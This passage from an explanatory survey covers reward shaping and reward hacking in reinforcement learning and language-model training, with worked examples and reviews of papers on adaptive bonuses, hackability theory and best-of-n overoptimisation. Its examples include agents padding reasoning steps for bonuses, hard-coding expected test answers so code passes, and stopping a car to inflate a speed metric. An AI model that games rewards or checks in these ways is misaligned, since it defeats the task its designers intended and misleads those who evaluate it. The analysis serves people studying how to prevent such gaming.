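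Novelty bonuses are not potential-based, and Bahrpeyma notes that an uncorrected bonus can lead the agent to favour novelty over finishing the task. One correction, generalised reward matching, subtracts every bonus before the attempt ends, adjusting for discounting. With γ = 0.9, cancelling a bonus of 0.1 three steps later requires subtracting 0.1 / 0.9³, or about 0.137. Watching the screen would then earn nothing over the whole attempt, though the agent would still get an early signal to explore.

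### Bonuses learned from success

An agent's record of successes and failures can also supply the bonus. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewards each state according to how often it appears in successful attempts. If a state has appeared N_S times in successes and N_F times in failures, the bonus is a random draw from the distribution

Beta(N_S + 1, N_F + 1).

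This distribution runs from 0 to 1, peaks at the observed success rate, N_S / (N_S + N_F), and narrows as evidence accumulates. After three successes and one failure, the draws average 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18. After 300 successes and 100 failures, they average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A state the agent has never visited is equally likely to get any value between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. Early in training, when most attempts fail, that is more than most visited states receive, so the rule encourages exploration. Later, the rule mainly directs the agent to states where it has succeeded.

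The random draws also help keep the agent from giving up on states that failed through bad luck. A state with two failures and no successes has an average bonus of only 0.25, but one draw in eight exceeds 0.5. An agent that used the averages would have less reason to return and discover that the state was promising. However, the success rate has the same weakness as the verification steps discussed earlier: a state can appear in many successes without contributing to them.

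Haozhe Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, train a second agent to set the bonus. Their system, ReLara, has a policy agent that acts and a reward agent that observes the state and action and proposes a number. The policy agent trains on

task reward + β × proposed reward, with β above 0 and at most 1.

The reward agent trains on the task reward alone, so it should learn to output bonuses that lead the policy agent to complete the task. At first these bonuses are random, which pushes the policy agent in varied directions. When the policy agent trains on a stored move, ReLara replaces the old bonus with a new one from the reward agent. This keeps the bonus current, but because it isn't potential-based, there is no telescoping sum to guarantee that the task's optimal policy stays the same.

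Haozhe Ma and colleagues argue that the optimal policy stays consistent with the task because the reward agent's only objective is the task. This is a reason to hope that training will correct bad proposals, but it doesn't prove that it will. The policy agent optimises the sum, including any mistakes in the proposed reward. The reward agent's own problem is also hard, because it does not observe the policy agent's parameters and its proposals affect behaviour only through later updates. Ma and colleagues report better performance than six other methods on robot and control tasks where the only reward was 1 for meeting the target, but they say that there is no formal proof of convergence yet.

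### Guidance that fades with competence

A designer can keep the same source of guidance and change only its weight. *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms. After each attempt, a small vision-language model produces a structured report on what went wrong, based on sampled frames. The system encodes the report as a vector and compares it with the camera images. This produces one signal that measures whether the arm is moving closer to the goal and another that measures whether it is moving in the direction the report recommends. The system blends the two into a guidance reward r̃ between −1 and 1.

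The task reward is −1 or 1. Guidance applies only at steps where it is −1, with a weight of

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P).

P is an estimate of competence between 0 and 1. It is the larger of a running average of the success rate and the square of the proportion of steps in the current batch that moved closer to the goal. The learner trains on r_task + ρr̃ at unsuccessful steps and on r_task alone at successful ones.

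If ρ_min is 0.1 and ρ_max is 0.5, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time and moves closer to the goal in half its steps has P = 0.25 and a weight ρ = 0.40. Once it succeeds 90% of the time, ρ is at most 0.14. The weight never reaches zero at unsuccessful steps, so the final policy still trains on a reward that includes some guidance.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe their approach as potential-based, but they pass each difference in potential through tanh, which compresses large values more than small ones, so the sum no longer telescopes. Without discounting or further scaling, an arm that raises its potential by 1 in ten equal steps receives 10 × tanh(0.1), or about 1.00. If it then loses all of that potential in one step, the penalty is tanh(1), or about 0.76. The arm ends where it began with a net reward of 0.24, so it gains by approaching slowly and retreating fast. The gate reduces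 this incentive because it would count the exploit as competence. If every step in the batch followed this pattern, ten in eleven would move closer to the goal, P would be at least 0.83, and ρ would fall to 0.17 or less.

The paper reports average success rates 9.0% above the best earlier methods on ten manipulation tasks with random goals, 5.3% above with fixed goals, and 17% above on a second set of tasks. These results are for the whole system, including the reports and the way it aligns them with images, so they do not show how much the fading weight contributed.

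### Choosing among candidate rewards

When a language model has written several reward functions, the designer may not know which to use until an agent has trained with them. The usual method, as in Eureka, trains an agent with each for the same length of time, which wastes computing on the poor ones. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the choice as part of learning:

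1. Generate K candidate rewards and start a separate policy for each.
2. Choose one candidate and train its policy for a short period.
3. Evaluate that policy on the task reward and update the estimates for its candidate.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the policy with the best task reward.

The second step is difficult because a system that always picks the current leader may commit to a reward that helps at first and then stops helping, while continuing to sample every candidate leaves too little time for the best one. ORSO's preferred rule, D³RB, tracks regret, the gap between the best achievable task reward and what a policy earns. It tries to keep regret even across the candidates, so a poor candidate is selected only until its total regret is about the same as the best candidate's.

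With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret from the turns given to any one candidate is no more than

6d√(n + 1) + 5c√((n + 1) ln(K ln T / δ)).

Here n is the number of turns given to the best candidate, T is the total number of turns, c is a constant, and d measures how quickly the best candidate's own regret grows. If n quadruples while d stays the same, the bound roughly doubles, so the regret per turn falls. The number of candidates, K, appears inside a logarithm, so adding candidates raises the bound very little.

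This result assumes that one candidate is ahead of all the others in cumulative reward at every stage, and that its average keeps improving. ORSO's motivating example doesn't fit that assumption, because one reward leads early and then levels off, and another overtakes it. The bound covers a best candidate that starts slowly only if the others start no faster.

In tests on six simulated control tasks, ORSO at the largest budget earned on average 56% more task reward than training every candidate equally. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues estimate that equal training needed up to eight processors in parallel to match the human-written rewards as quickly as ORSO did with one. Simple selection rules also did much better than equal training, which suggests that much of the gain comes from not wasting time on poor candidates. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, D³RB still found good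 rewards among 48 or 96 candidates, while the greedier rules on average did not beat the human-written one.

ORSO needs a reliable task reward to judge the candidates. Its developers note that this can be hard to write for tasks with qualitative goals, such as making a four-legged robot walk with a "nice" gait. Within one set of candidates, each policy trains on a single reward, so ORSO avoids the disruption of changing a learner's objective during training.

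#### Changing the reward for one learner

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study that disruption in *RHYVE*. Their system pauses training, makes copies of the agent, trains each copy briefly with a different reward, and compares the copies on the same measure of success. The comparison is fair because the copies start out identical, but it may still be uninformative. If two rewards differ only in how they score an open drawer, for example, an agent that never reaches the handle gives no evidence about which is better. In the experiments, rankings from weak agents were unstable or favoured a reward that was useful only early in training. Rankings became reliable once the agent was competent enough, and the level of competence needed varied by task.

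On a task where a robot arm has to open a cabinet, the system compared schedules that began with a dense reward and later switched to one closer to the task:

| Schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, with a potential to smooth the switch | 0.314 | 0.036 |

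The figures are averages over eight runs. The short warm-up did best on both measures, but even with it, the agent lost more than half its peak performance by the end. In the last row, the potential came from the value estimates the agent had learned before the switch. In theory, adding this potential to the new reward leaves the best policy unchanged, yet final success fell from 0.163 to 0.036. Wu and colleagues say that such a potential can carry stale or noisy estimates into the new phase.

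The best schedule also depended on the candidate rewards. The short warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards written by a language model, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. Results varied widely between runs, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that any fixed warm-up works everywhere.

### Rewriting the reward system

Creative writing and roleplay may have no task reward for comparing candidates, so a language model usually judges each response against a list of criteria. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this judge can become unreliable as the agent improves. The agent may learn to score well without writing well, it may produce kinds of response that the criteria don't cover, or its responses may all score about the same. Similar scores are a problem for GRPO because it magnifies small differences within a group, even when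 they are meaningless.

EvoRS reviews the reward system after every five training steps. A language-model designer reads recent responses and a record of how each score was produced, diagnoses the main fault, and proposes several limited changes to the criteria, how the system scores them, or how it combines the scores. The current system and each proposal then score the same recent responses. EvoRS adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault, provided that good responses still score well and the scores still separate better answers from worse ones. If no proposal qualifies, the reward system stays the same.

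Adding a criterion may not be enough to discourage a fault. Suppose a response scores 9 out of 10 on each of four criteria but contains invented statistics. A fifth criterion for factual support, on which it scores 2, lowers its average only to 7.6. Deducting 5 points from the original average for unsupported claims instead would lower it to 4, giving the agent a clear incentive to avoid such responses.

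Li and colleagues trained agents on 944 writing instructions and 5,000 roleplay prompts. They report that EvoRS improved on the original policy by 2.107 points in writing and 4.767 in roleplay, and that each of three judge models scored it highest among the methods compared. One baseline started with the same scoring system but kept it fixed, so EvoRS's revisions to that system are a plausible cause of the difference. Li and colleagues also report less reward hacking, but models designed the reward, applied it and judged the outcome, so a preference shared by those models could persist through every stage.

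*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that talk to simulated users, for example to find out what a customer wants before acting. It lets a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, change almost the entire training setup. The coding agent reads the transcripts and logs at fixed intervals. It can then add or remove rewards for intermediate progress, repair a faulty tool or checker, and adjust training settings. It can also change how often the simulated user follows explicit rules instead of improvising with a language model. Changes that pass a limited check take effect without a restart.

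The case for such wide powers is that changing the reward cannot always repair a faulty interaction. If a simulated customer gives away information that the agent was supposed to ask for, the agent loses the chance to practise asking, whatever the reward. EAU improved the overall score by 14.7% to 15.0% over the strongest baseline, and increased successful completion on ColBench, a benchmark of collaborative tasks, by up to 36.7%. These gains reflect changes to the reward, the user, the environment and the training settings, as well as experience carried from one run to the next. In the paper's illustrated example, EAU restarted three times before completing two full runs. The results therefore support supervising the whole process, but do not isolate the contribution of the changing rewards.

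### The agent helps to make its next reward

In most of these methods, the agent's behaviour produces the data used to make the next reward, which then changes the behaviour. This feedback loop can correct a fault but can also bring it back.

Both can happen in the corridor with a simplified version of the success-rate bonus. Suppose the agent earns 0.2 times a cell's success rate whenever it enters A or B, and every attempt visits both. After 40 successes and 10 failures, each cell's rate is 0.8, so each move between them earns 0.16. Walking out returns 0.16 + 0.9 = 1.06. Moving back and forth forever would return 0.16 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.60, so the agent learns to stay until its time runs out.

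Each of those attempts counts as a failure. After 30 of them, the success rate is 40 out of 80, the bonus is 0.10, and both policies return 1.00. One more failure makes leaving the better choice. Once the agent starts leaving again, its successes raise the rate above 0.5, and staying becomes the better choice. The best policy for the shaped reward therefore keeps changing even though the corridor and the task reward stay the same.

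Human trainers can create a similar loop. A trainer may praise a robot for its first successful step but ignore the same step once the robot can walk. Bahrpeyma cites work by MacGlashan and colleagues showing that people judge an action relative to the learner's current behaviour. Their method, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an advantage (a measure of whether an action was better than the agent's usual one) rather than as a reward. RetroAgent gives a bonus only for progress beyond an earlier level, so the bonus also depends on the agent's competence, but RetroAgent uses it as a reward. Bahrpeyma leaves open whether using relative feedback as a reward causes instability in other methods.

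Testing a new reward on the agent's recent behaviour can miss loopholes. EvoRS compares proposed rewards on responses that the agent wrote while training on the old reward. A proposal may score all of those responses correctly and still contain a loophole that the agent finds only after training on it. Revising the reward more often gives the agent less time to exploit each loophole, but also less time to adapt to each revision.

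An abrupt change in the reward can even cause training to discourage good behaviour. Suppose an agent almost always succeeds, earning 1 for the task and 0.5 in bonuses, so its critic has learned to predict 1.5. If the designer removes the bonuses overnight, the next success returns 1, which is 0.5 less than predicted. Training then makes the successful actions less likely until the critic's prediction adjusts. Withdrawing the bonuses gradually would cause smaller errors but leave a possibly harmful bonus in place for longer. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as unresolved, so for now designers have to find a workable speed by experiment.

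## How a shaped reward changes what the agent pursues

An agent may collect bonuses and neglect its task for any of three reasons, so revising the bonus may not fix the problem. The bonus may be misleading, giving some other policy a higher shaped reward than the policy that is best for the task. The task reward may be flawed, so that the policy that maximises it was never what the designers wanted, and shaping can help the agent find that policy sooner. Or training may be incomplete, in which case the right policy has the highest shaped reward but the agent has settled on another one.

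These causes need different treatment. Removing a misleading bonus ends the distortion, but removing a bonus does not repair a flawed task reward. More training may help an agent that stopped too early, whereas it tends to make the other two problems worse. A designer who has a record of good behaviour, such as games played by people, can often tell the causes apart by scoring that record and the trained agent with the same rewards:

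| Cause | Shaped reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading bonus | Agent scores higher | Agent scores lower |
| Flawed task reward | Agent usually scores higher | Agent scores higher |
| Incomplete training | Agent scores lower | Agent usually scores lower |

The comparison is less clear when several causes occur together.

### An agent paid to reflect

Suppose an agent earns 1 for success and 0.1 for each reflection step, with a limit of 20 steps and no discounting. A sound solution takes four working steps and one reflection, always succeeds, and earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The agent can also add 16 reflections to the same four working steps. Even if the extra text confuses the agent and cuts its success rate to 60%, it earns 0.6 + 16 × 0.1 = 2.2 on average.

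The 16 reflections alone give a reward of 1.6, so padding would beat the sound solution even if it made every attempt fail. If padded attempts succeed less than 40% of the time, the agent gets even more reward, 2.0, by dropping the working steps and reflecting 20 times.

The bonus would have to be much smaller to prevent this. Padding adds 15 reflections and lowers expected success by 0.4, so it increases the expected return whenever the bonus per reflection is above 0.4 / 15, or about 0.027. If padding did not lower the success rate, any positive bonus would make it worthwhile. Discounting does not necessarily prevent padding. With γ = 0.9 and all the reflections at the start, the padded attempt returns about 0.90 and the sound one about 0.76.

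GRPO would push the agent in the same direction. Suppose a group has three short correct solutions that score 1.1 each, three padded attempts that succeed and score 2.6 each, and two padded attempts that fail and score 1.6 each. The short correct solutions have an advantage of about −1.04 and the padded failures about −0.28, so training discourages the short correct solutions more strongly.

### Other ways a bonus can mislead

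The agent gains from the reflections by repeating them, as the agent in the bicycle example did by riding in circles. Even a one-time bonus can do harm if it outweighs the drop in success from earning it. Suppose a search agent gets 0.5 for opening a primary source. On some questions it succeeds 90% of the time if it answers from a summary it already has, but only 50% of the time if it opens the long source first and runs short of space. The expected shaped reward is 0.9 for answering from the summary and 1.0 for opening the source, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to open the source.

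A bonus for being close to success can lead an agent to delay finishing, because finishing ends the bonus. If an agent gets 0.05 for each step it spends beside the exit and 1 for leaving, then with 100 steps left it gets 5 by waiting and only 1 by leaving immediately. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) recounts a case from earlier work in which an agent trained on a learned reward for Pong hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

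Penalties can make it best to do nothing, as in the grid where the agent turned on the spot. If success earns 1, each tool call carries a penalty of 0.05 and a task needs eight calls, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it does better to give up at once. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the beginning of the level, where they collected a high reward without playing.

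The harm a bonus can do depends on its size relative to the task reward. Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest expected total shaping reward across all policies. The policy that maximises the shaped reward can fall short of the best task return by at most W, because bonuses cannot make up for a larger loss. In the reflection example, W is 2.0 and success earns a reward of only 1, so the bound does not rule out a policy that always fails. With a bonus of 0.005 per reflection, W would be 0.1, and the optimal policy's success rate could be at most ten percentage points below the best achievable. The bound applies only to the optimal policy, and during training GRPO's rescaling can still magnify a tiny bonus in groups where every attempt fails.

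### The boat race

The best-known example of an agent collecting reward without doing its task comes from a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a game in which most people would try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect this aim of finishing, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it.

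The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Its policy earned more than good play did, so incomplete training cannot explain this behaviour.

The targets came with the game, and their points were the only reward. DeepMind (2020) presents the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which makes the race a case of a misleading bonus. If the score is the task reward, however, the race is a case of a flawed task reward. The choice hardly matters mathematically, because any proxy equals the right reward plus some difference, which can count as a shaping term. It matters in practice because a designer can remove a misleading bonus and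 keep the task reward, whereas OpenAI would have had to write a reward for finishing.

### When shaping speeds up an existing fault

A flaw in the task reward may have no effect while the agent is too weak to exploit it. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 only if its program passes all ten tests, but a program can pass by storing the expected answers. If an untrained agent stores the right answer for any one test 10% of the time, independently of the others, it will store all ten about once in ten billion attempts, so it would almost certainly never earn the reward this way during training.

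With a bonus for each test passed, a single stored answer now earns some reward, so the agent can learn the answers one at a time. The bonus makes this cheat much easier to learn, though the task reward always permitted it. Programs that pass all ten tests scored highest before the bonus and still do.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses a flawed reward as

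r = αq + (1 − α)s.

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s measures a feature that people favour in their recorded preferences although it does not matter in use, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. If s measures confidence of tone and α is 0.8, a careful answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.74, while a worse but more confident answer with q = 0.7 and s = 1 gets 0.76.

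That gap of 0.02 can have a large effect. Training on preferences usually includes a penalty, with strength λ, for departing from the original model. In theory, the best trained policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). If both answers start out equally likely, the confident one becomes 1.2 times as likely as the careful one when λ is 0.1, and 7.4 times as likely when λ is 0.01. The paper also gives an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in the training data.

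### When the agent stops short

Suppose a maze has a near exit with a reward of 0.6 and a far exit with a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the potential is highest beside the near exit. If the designer sets the potential to zero at both exits, the far exit remains the better choice. But the potential draws the agent to the near exit in its early attempts, and once it reliably gets 0.6 there, it may rarely explore far enough to find the far exit. The 1999 theorem still holds, because it concerns which policy is best, and the agent hasn't found that policy.

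Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that settling on a suboptimal policy is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning, and that better optimisation can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. In earlier work, an agent in a simulated running task discovered cartwheeling, which beat previous results by so much that it broke the simulator. More training may therefore remove poor behaviour that comes from incomplete training, but it may also lead the agent to an exploit it had not yet found.

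Errors in the training program can look like incomplete training. In the replay problems that Bahrpeyma analyses, the reward the learner receives no longer matches the formula. This mismatch creates a misleading bonus even if the formula itself was safe, and further training can entrench it.

### A stricter test than the best policy

Because training passes through many policies before it reaches the best one, if it ever does, Skalse and colleagues compare how two rewards rank all of them. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

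J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that increases one return can never decrease the other.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the attic is worth half as much. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no set of rooms gets more proxy reward than another set that is worth more to the owner, so the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair.

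That changes once the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the attic, it earns a reward of 1 and its work is worth 1. If it always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, it earns only 0.9 on average, but its work is worth 1.9.

The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. Under this assumption, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

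This is because a policy's return is a sum over all states and actions. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a state, multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take it there. If two rewards are both informative and rank the policies differently, some small change in those expected counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies leaves room for that change.

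The result also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the optimum and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies, because both contain an open set. It can fail for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward function and any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, another informative reward ranks the list differently but is still unhackable.

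Under the theorem, a designer can add potential-based shaping to an informative task reward without making it hackable, because the shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and so keeps the ranking. (The paper's abstract would wrongly rule this out, because the only unhackable case it mentions is one in which one reward is constant.) Any bonus that changes the ranking while leaving the shaped reward informative is hackable over the full set of policies, even if the best policy stays the same.

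In the corridor, for example, leaving was still the best policy when entering B earned a bonus of 0.2, but the bonus reverses the ranking of two worse policies. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever has a shaped return of 1.05 and a task return of 0. An agent that flips a coin in A to choose between pushing against the wall and moving right, and always leaves once it reaches B, has a shaped return of 1.00 and a task return of 0.82. If training takes the agent from the second policy to the first, the shaped return rises but the agent stops solving the task.

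Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that training would almost never encounter and treats the two rewards symmetrically. A dishwashing agent that solved climate change instead would score badly on clean dishes but well on human welfare. That policy would make the pair hackable, though nobody needs to guard against it. Hacking is impossible with an unhackable pair, and possible but not certain with a hackable one.

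*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later, more practical definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the padding agent, which succeeds 60% of the time, is the best policy for such a proxy. It would count as hacking if the reference agent succeeded 80% of the time, but not if the reference agent succeeded 40% of the time, even though a sound solution that always works was available.

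### What happened as agents became more capable

The theorem shows that an agent can raise a proxy while lowering the true reward, but only experiments can show how often this happens in training. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, managing blood glucose and playing Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used a different measure of the same concept, and one measured only part of the road network. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and evaluated them on the true reward.

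In the experiments, agents were made more capable mainly by giving them larger neural networks, with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters, depending on the task. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and the agents began to behave in a different way.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for average speed as a proxy for short average commuting time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car never finished its commute. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

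The same study measured how closely proxy and true reward agreed across sets of 30 attempts. Agents hacked their proxies even where the correlation was clearly positive, both early in training and afterwards. A correlation in recorded attempts doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimise, because training moves the agent towards attempts that may not be in the record.

Greater capability was not always harmful. When the Riverraid agents were rewarded for staying alive and shooting little, larger networks generally steered better and survived longer. They passed more checkpoints, which raised the game's score, the true reward. The experiments used networks trained from scratch in 2022 on deliberately faulty proxies, so the five-out-of-nine result does not estimate how often rewards fail in practice.

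In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward is fixed and depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent tends to produce catastrophic outcomes unless the designer supplies more information about what people want than is practical. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount under these conditions avoids catastrophe and gives valuable results.

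These conclusions are about an idealised optimiser, so they don't establish how any existing agent behaves. Marklund and colleagues say that most reward hacking in earlier work was benign and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. Their result concerns a designer who leaves the objective unchanged while the agent's capabilities grow.

### Selecting too hard

A proxy reward can mislead even when nobody trains a model on it. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated the item most. As n grows, the selected answer is more likely to be one whose proxy reward overstates its quality.

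Suppose a proxy ranks answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and an answer at position u has a true value of u − u⁹. True value then rises with the proxy up to about the 76th percentile and falls to zero at the top.

| Answers written | Average rank of the chosen answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward out of three gives a higher true reward than taking a single answer, but choosing from 100 gives a much lower one. Khalaf and colleagues use "hacking threshold" for the point after which true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

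Despite its title, the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection becomes stronger. It applies to methods, including best-of-n, in which stronger selection steadily shifts probability towards answers with higher proxy scores. Under the theorem, any bounded, non-negative true reward has at most one turning point.

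That claim is too broad. If the true value is u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³, which is bounded and never negative, best-of-n gives about 0.139 with one answer, 0.148 with two, 0.140 with ten and 0.146 with 100. The result rises, falls and rises again, so it has two turning points. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the true reward rises to a single peak along the proxy's ranking and then falls, as in the table. Otherwise, a designer who finds a peak by trying larger and larger n cannot be sure it is the only one.

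Khalaf and colleagues observed the rise and fall in experiments. They trained small proxy reward models on preferences generated by a larger reward model, which served as the true reward, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the preferences at random. They then used the proxies to select from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs true reward peaked and then declined, while in others it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. Because the "true" reward was itself a model, the results show that selecting by one model's scores can lower another's, but not how people would have judged the answers.

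### Few rewards or many

If optimising an imperfect reward is risky, designers might prefer to reward only the final result. Yang and colleagues defend part of this view, arguing that a sparse reward gives a policy fewer things to exploit. The reflection example supports their argument, because without the bonus the padded attempt earns 0.6 and the sound one earns 1. Yang and colleagues also point out that sparse rewards do not prescribe how to play, which leaves room for unforeseen solutions such as the famous 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo.

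A sparse reward can still be hacked, even though it gives the agent fewer things to exploit. Skalse's theorem applies whether the agent is rewarded once at the end or many times along the way. Marklund and colleagues consider rewards on outcomes especially dangerous because they leave the choice of means open, which allows extreme moves as well as original ones. Their category isn't quite the same as sparse rewards, since an outcome in their model can include everything observed along the way.

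The main objection to rewarding only the result, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it also reinforces bad methods that produce a good result. Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions about documents. If it guesses, it is right 50% of the time. If it reads the document first, it is right only 45% of the time at the start because it reads badly, but with practice it would reach 90%. A reward for correct answers initially favours guessing, and if the agent stops reading, it never gets that practice. A reward for finding the relevant passage could keep it reading. But if the agent can also earn that reward by quoting passages at random, the reward only replaces guessing with random quoting.

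In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) used 600 training runs in five custom environments to test how three properties of the reward affect hacking: whether it was sparse or dense, how well it matched the true objective, and how complex it was. Dense rewards reduced the frequency of hacking by 18.7%, and a close match with the objective reduced it by 31.2%. Greater complexity raised it by 9.4%.

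This is evidence against the idea that sparse rewards are generally safer, but it comes from a single study in environments built for that purpose. Shihab and colleagues also developed automatic detectors for hacking, some of which compare proxy and true reward over short stretches of an attempt. A sparse reward is zero over most such stretches, so if the hacking frequencies depend on these detectors, part of the difference may come from how hacking was detected.

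Their results are also compatible with the warning that each added component gives the agent something else to exploit. The experiment varied density separately from complexity and from the match with the objective, whereas a designer who adds a bonus usually changes all three. A bonus of 0.1 for every reflection makes the reward denser, but also more complex and a worse match for solving the problem. The Sudoku checker described earlier also gives a dense reward, one for each correct digit, but an agent cannot collect all 40 rewards without solving the puzzle.

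## Reward hacking in the training and use of language models

Most steps of written reasoning have no checker as dependable as the one for Sudoku, so designers often train a network, called a process reward model, to score them. It learns from solutions whose steps are labelled, usually "right" or "wrong", and predicts labels for new steps. Human labels are expensive. A cheaper method finishes the solution many times from each step and counts the successes, but Yang and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting labels are often worse than human ones.

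In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that process reward models often work well for choosing among finished solutions. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewards for the final outcome can do better. Liu and colleagues attribute severe reward hacking to noise in the models' step scores, which may arise because too few steps have labels.

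### Adding up the scores of steps

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the way training combines the scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step t with its own score and all later ones:

sum credit = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Programs that choose among finished solutions usually judge each one by its lowest-scoring step, since a single mistake can spoil the answer. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training. If step w has the lowest score, then

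minimum credit = r_w for every step up to and including w, and 0 for every step after it.

Take a response with four steps, the third of which contains a mistake. With γ = 1, the two rules give:

| Step | Score | Sum credit | Minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2. Proposes a method | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 3. Makes a mistake | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4. Continues from the mistake | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

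Without a baseline, the sum makes both preparatory steps more likely, although the answer is wrong. The model can raise the total from 1.2 to 1.4 by stopping after step 2, and can raise it further by adding more preparatory steps worth 0.8 each. Like RLVMR's bonuses for tagged steps, the sum rewards the model for repeating whatever scores well. The minimum stays at −0.5 however much preparation the model adds to this response, and it discourages every step that led to the mistake.

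However, the minimum is also biased, because adding a step can never raise it. A correct solution with step scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 has a minimum of 0.6, but stopping after the first step gives 0.8. Unless the reward model gives incomplete answers lower scores, using the minimum rewards stopping early.

The new rule requires little new code. The program multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), then adds up the results as before. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the mistaken step in the example receives more than 99.9% of the weight, so the sum is almost exactly the lowest score.

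#### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people judged every step. They used the reward model to train three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy of one of these language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five sets of test problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
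| No training | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% after 80 updates |
| Step scores, minimum | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

(The paper gives 49.3% for the fourth row, but the five scores in its own table average 48.3%.)

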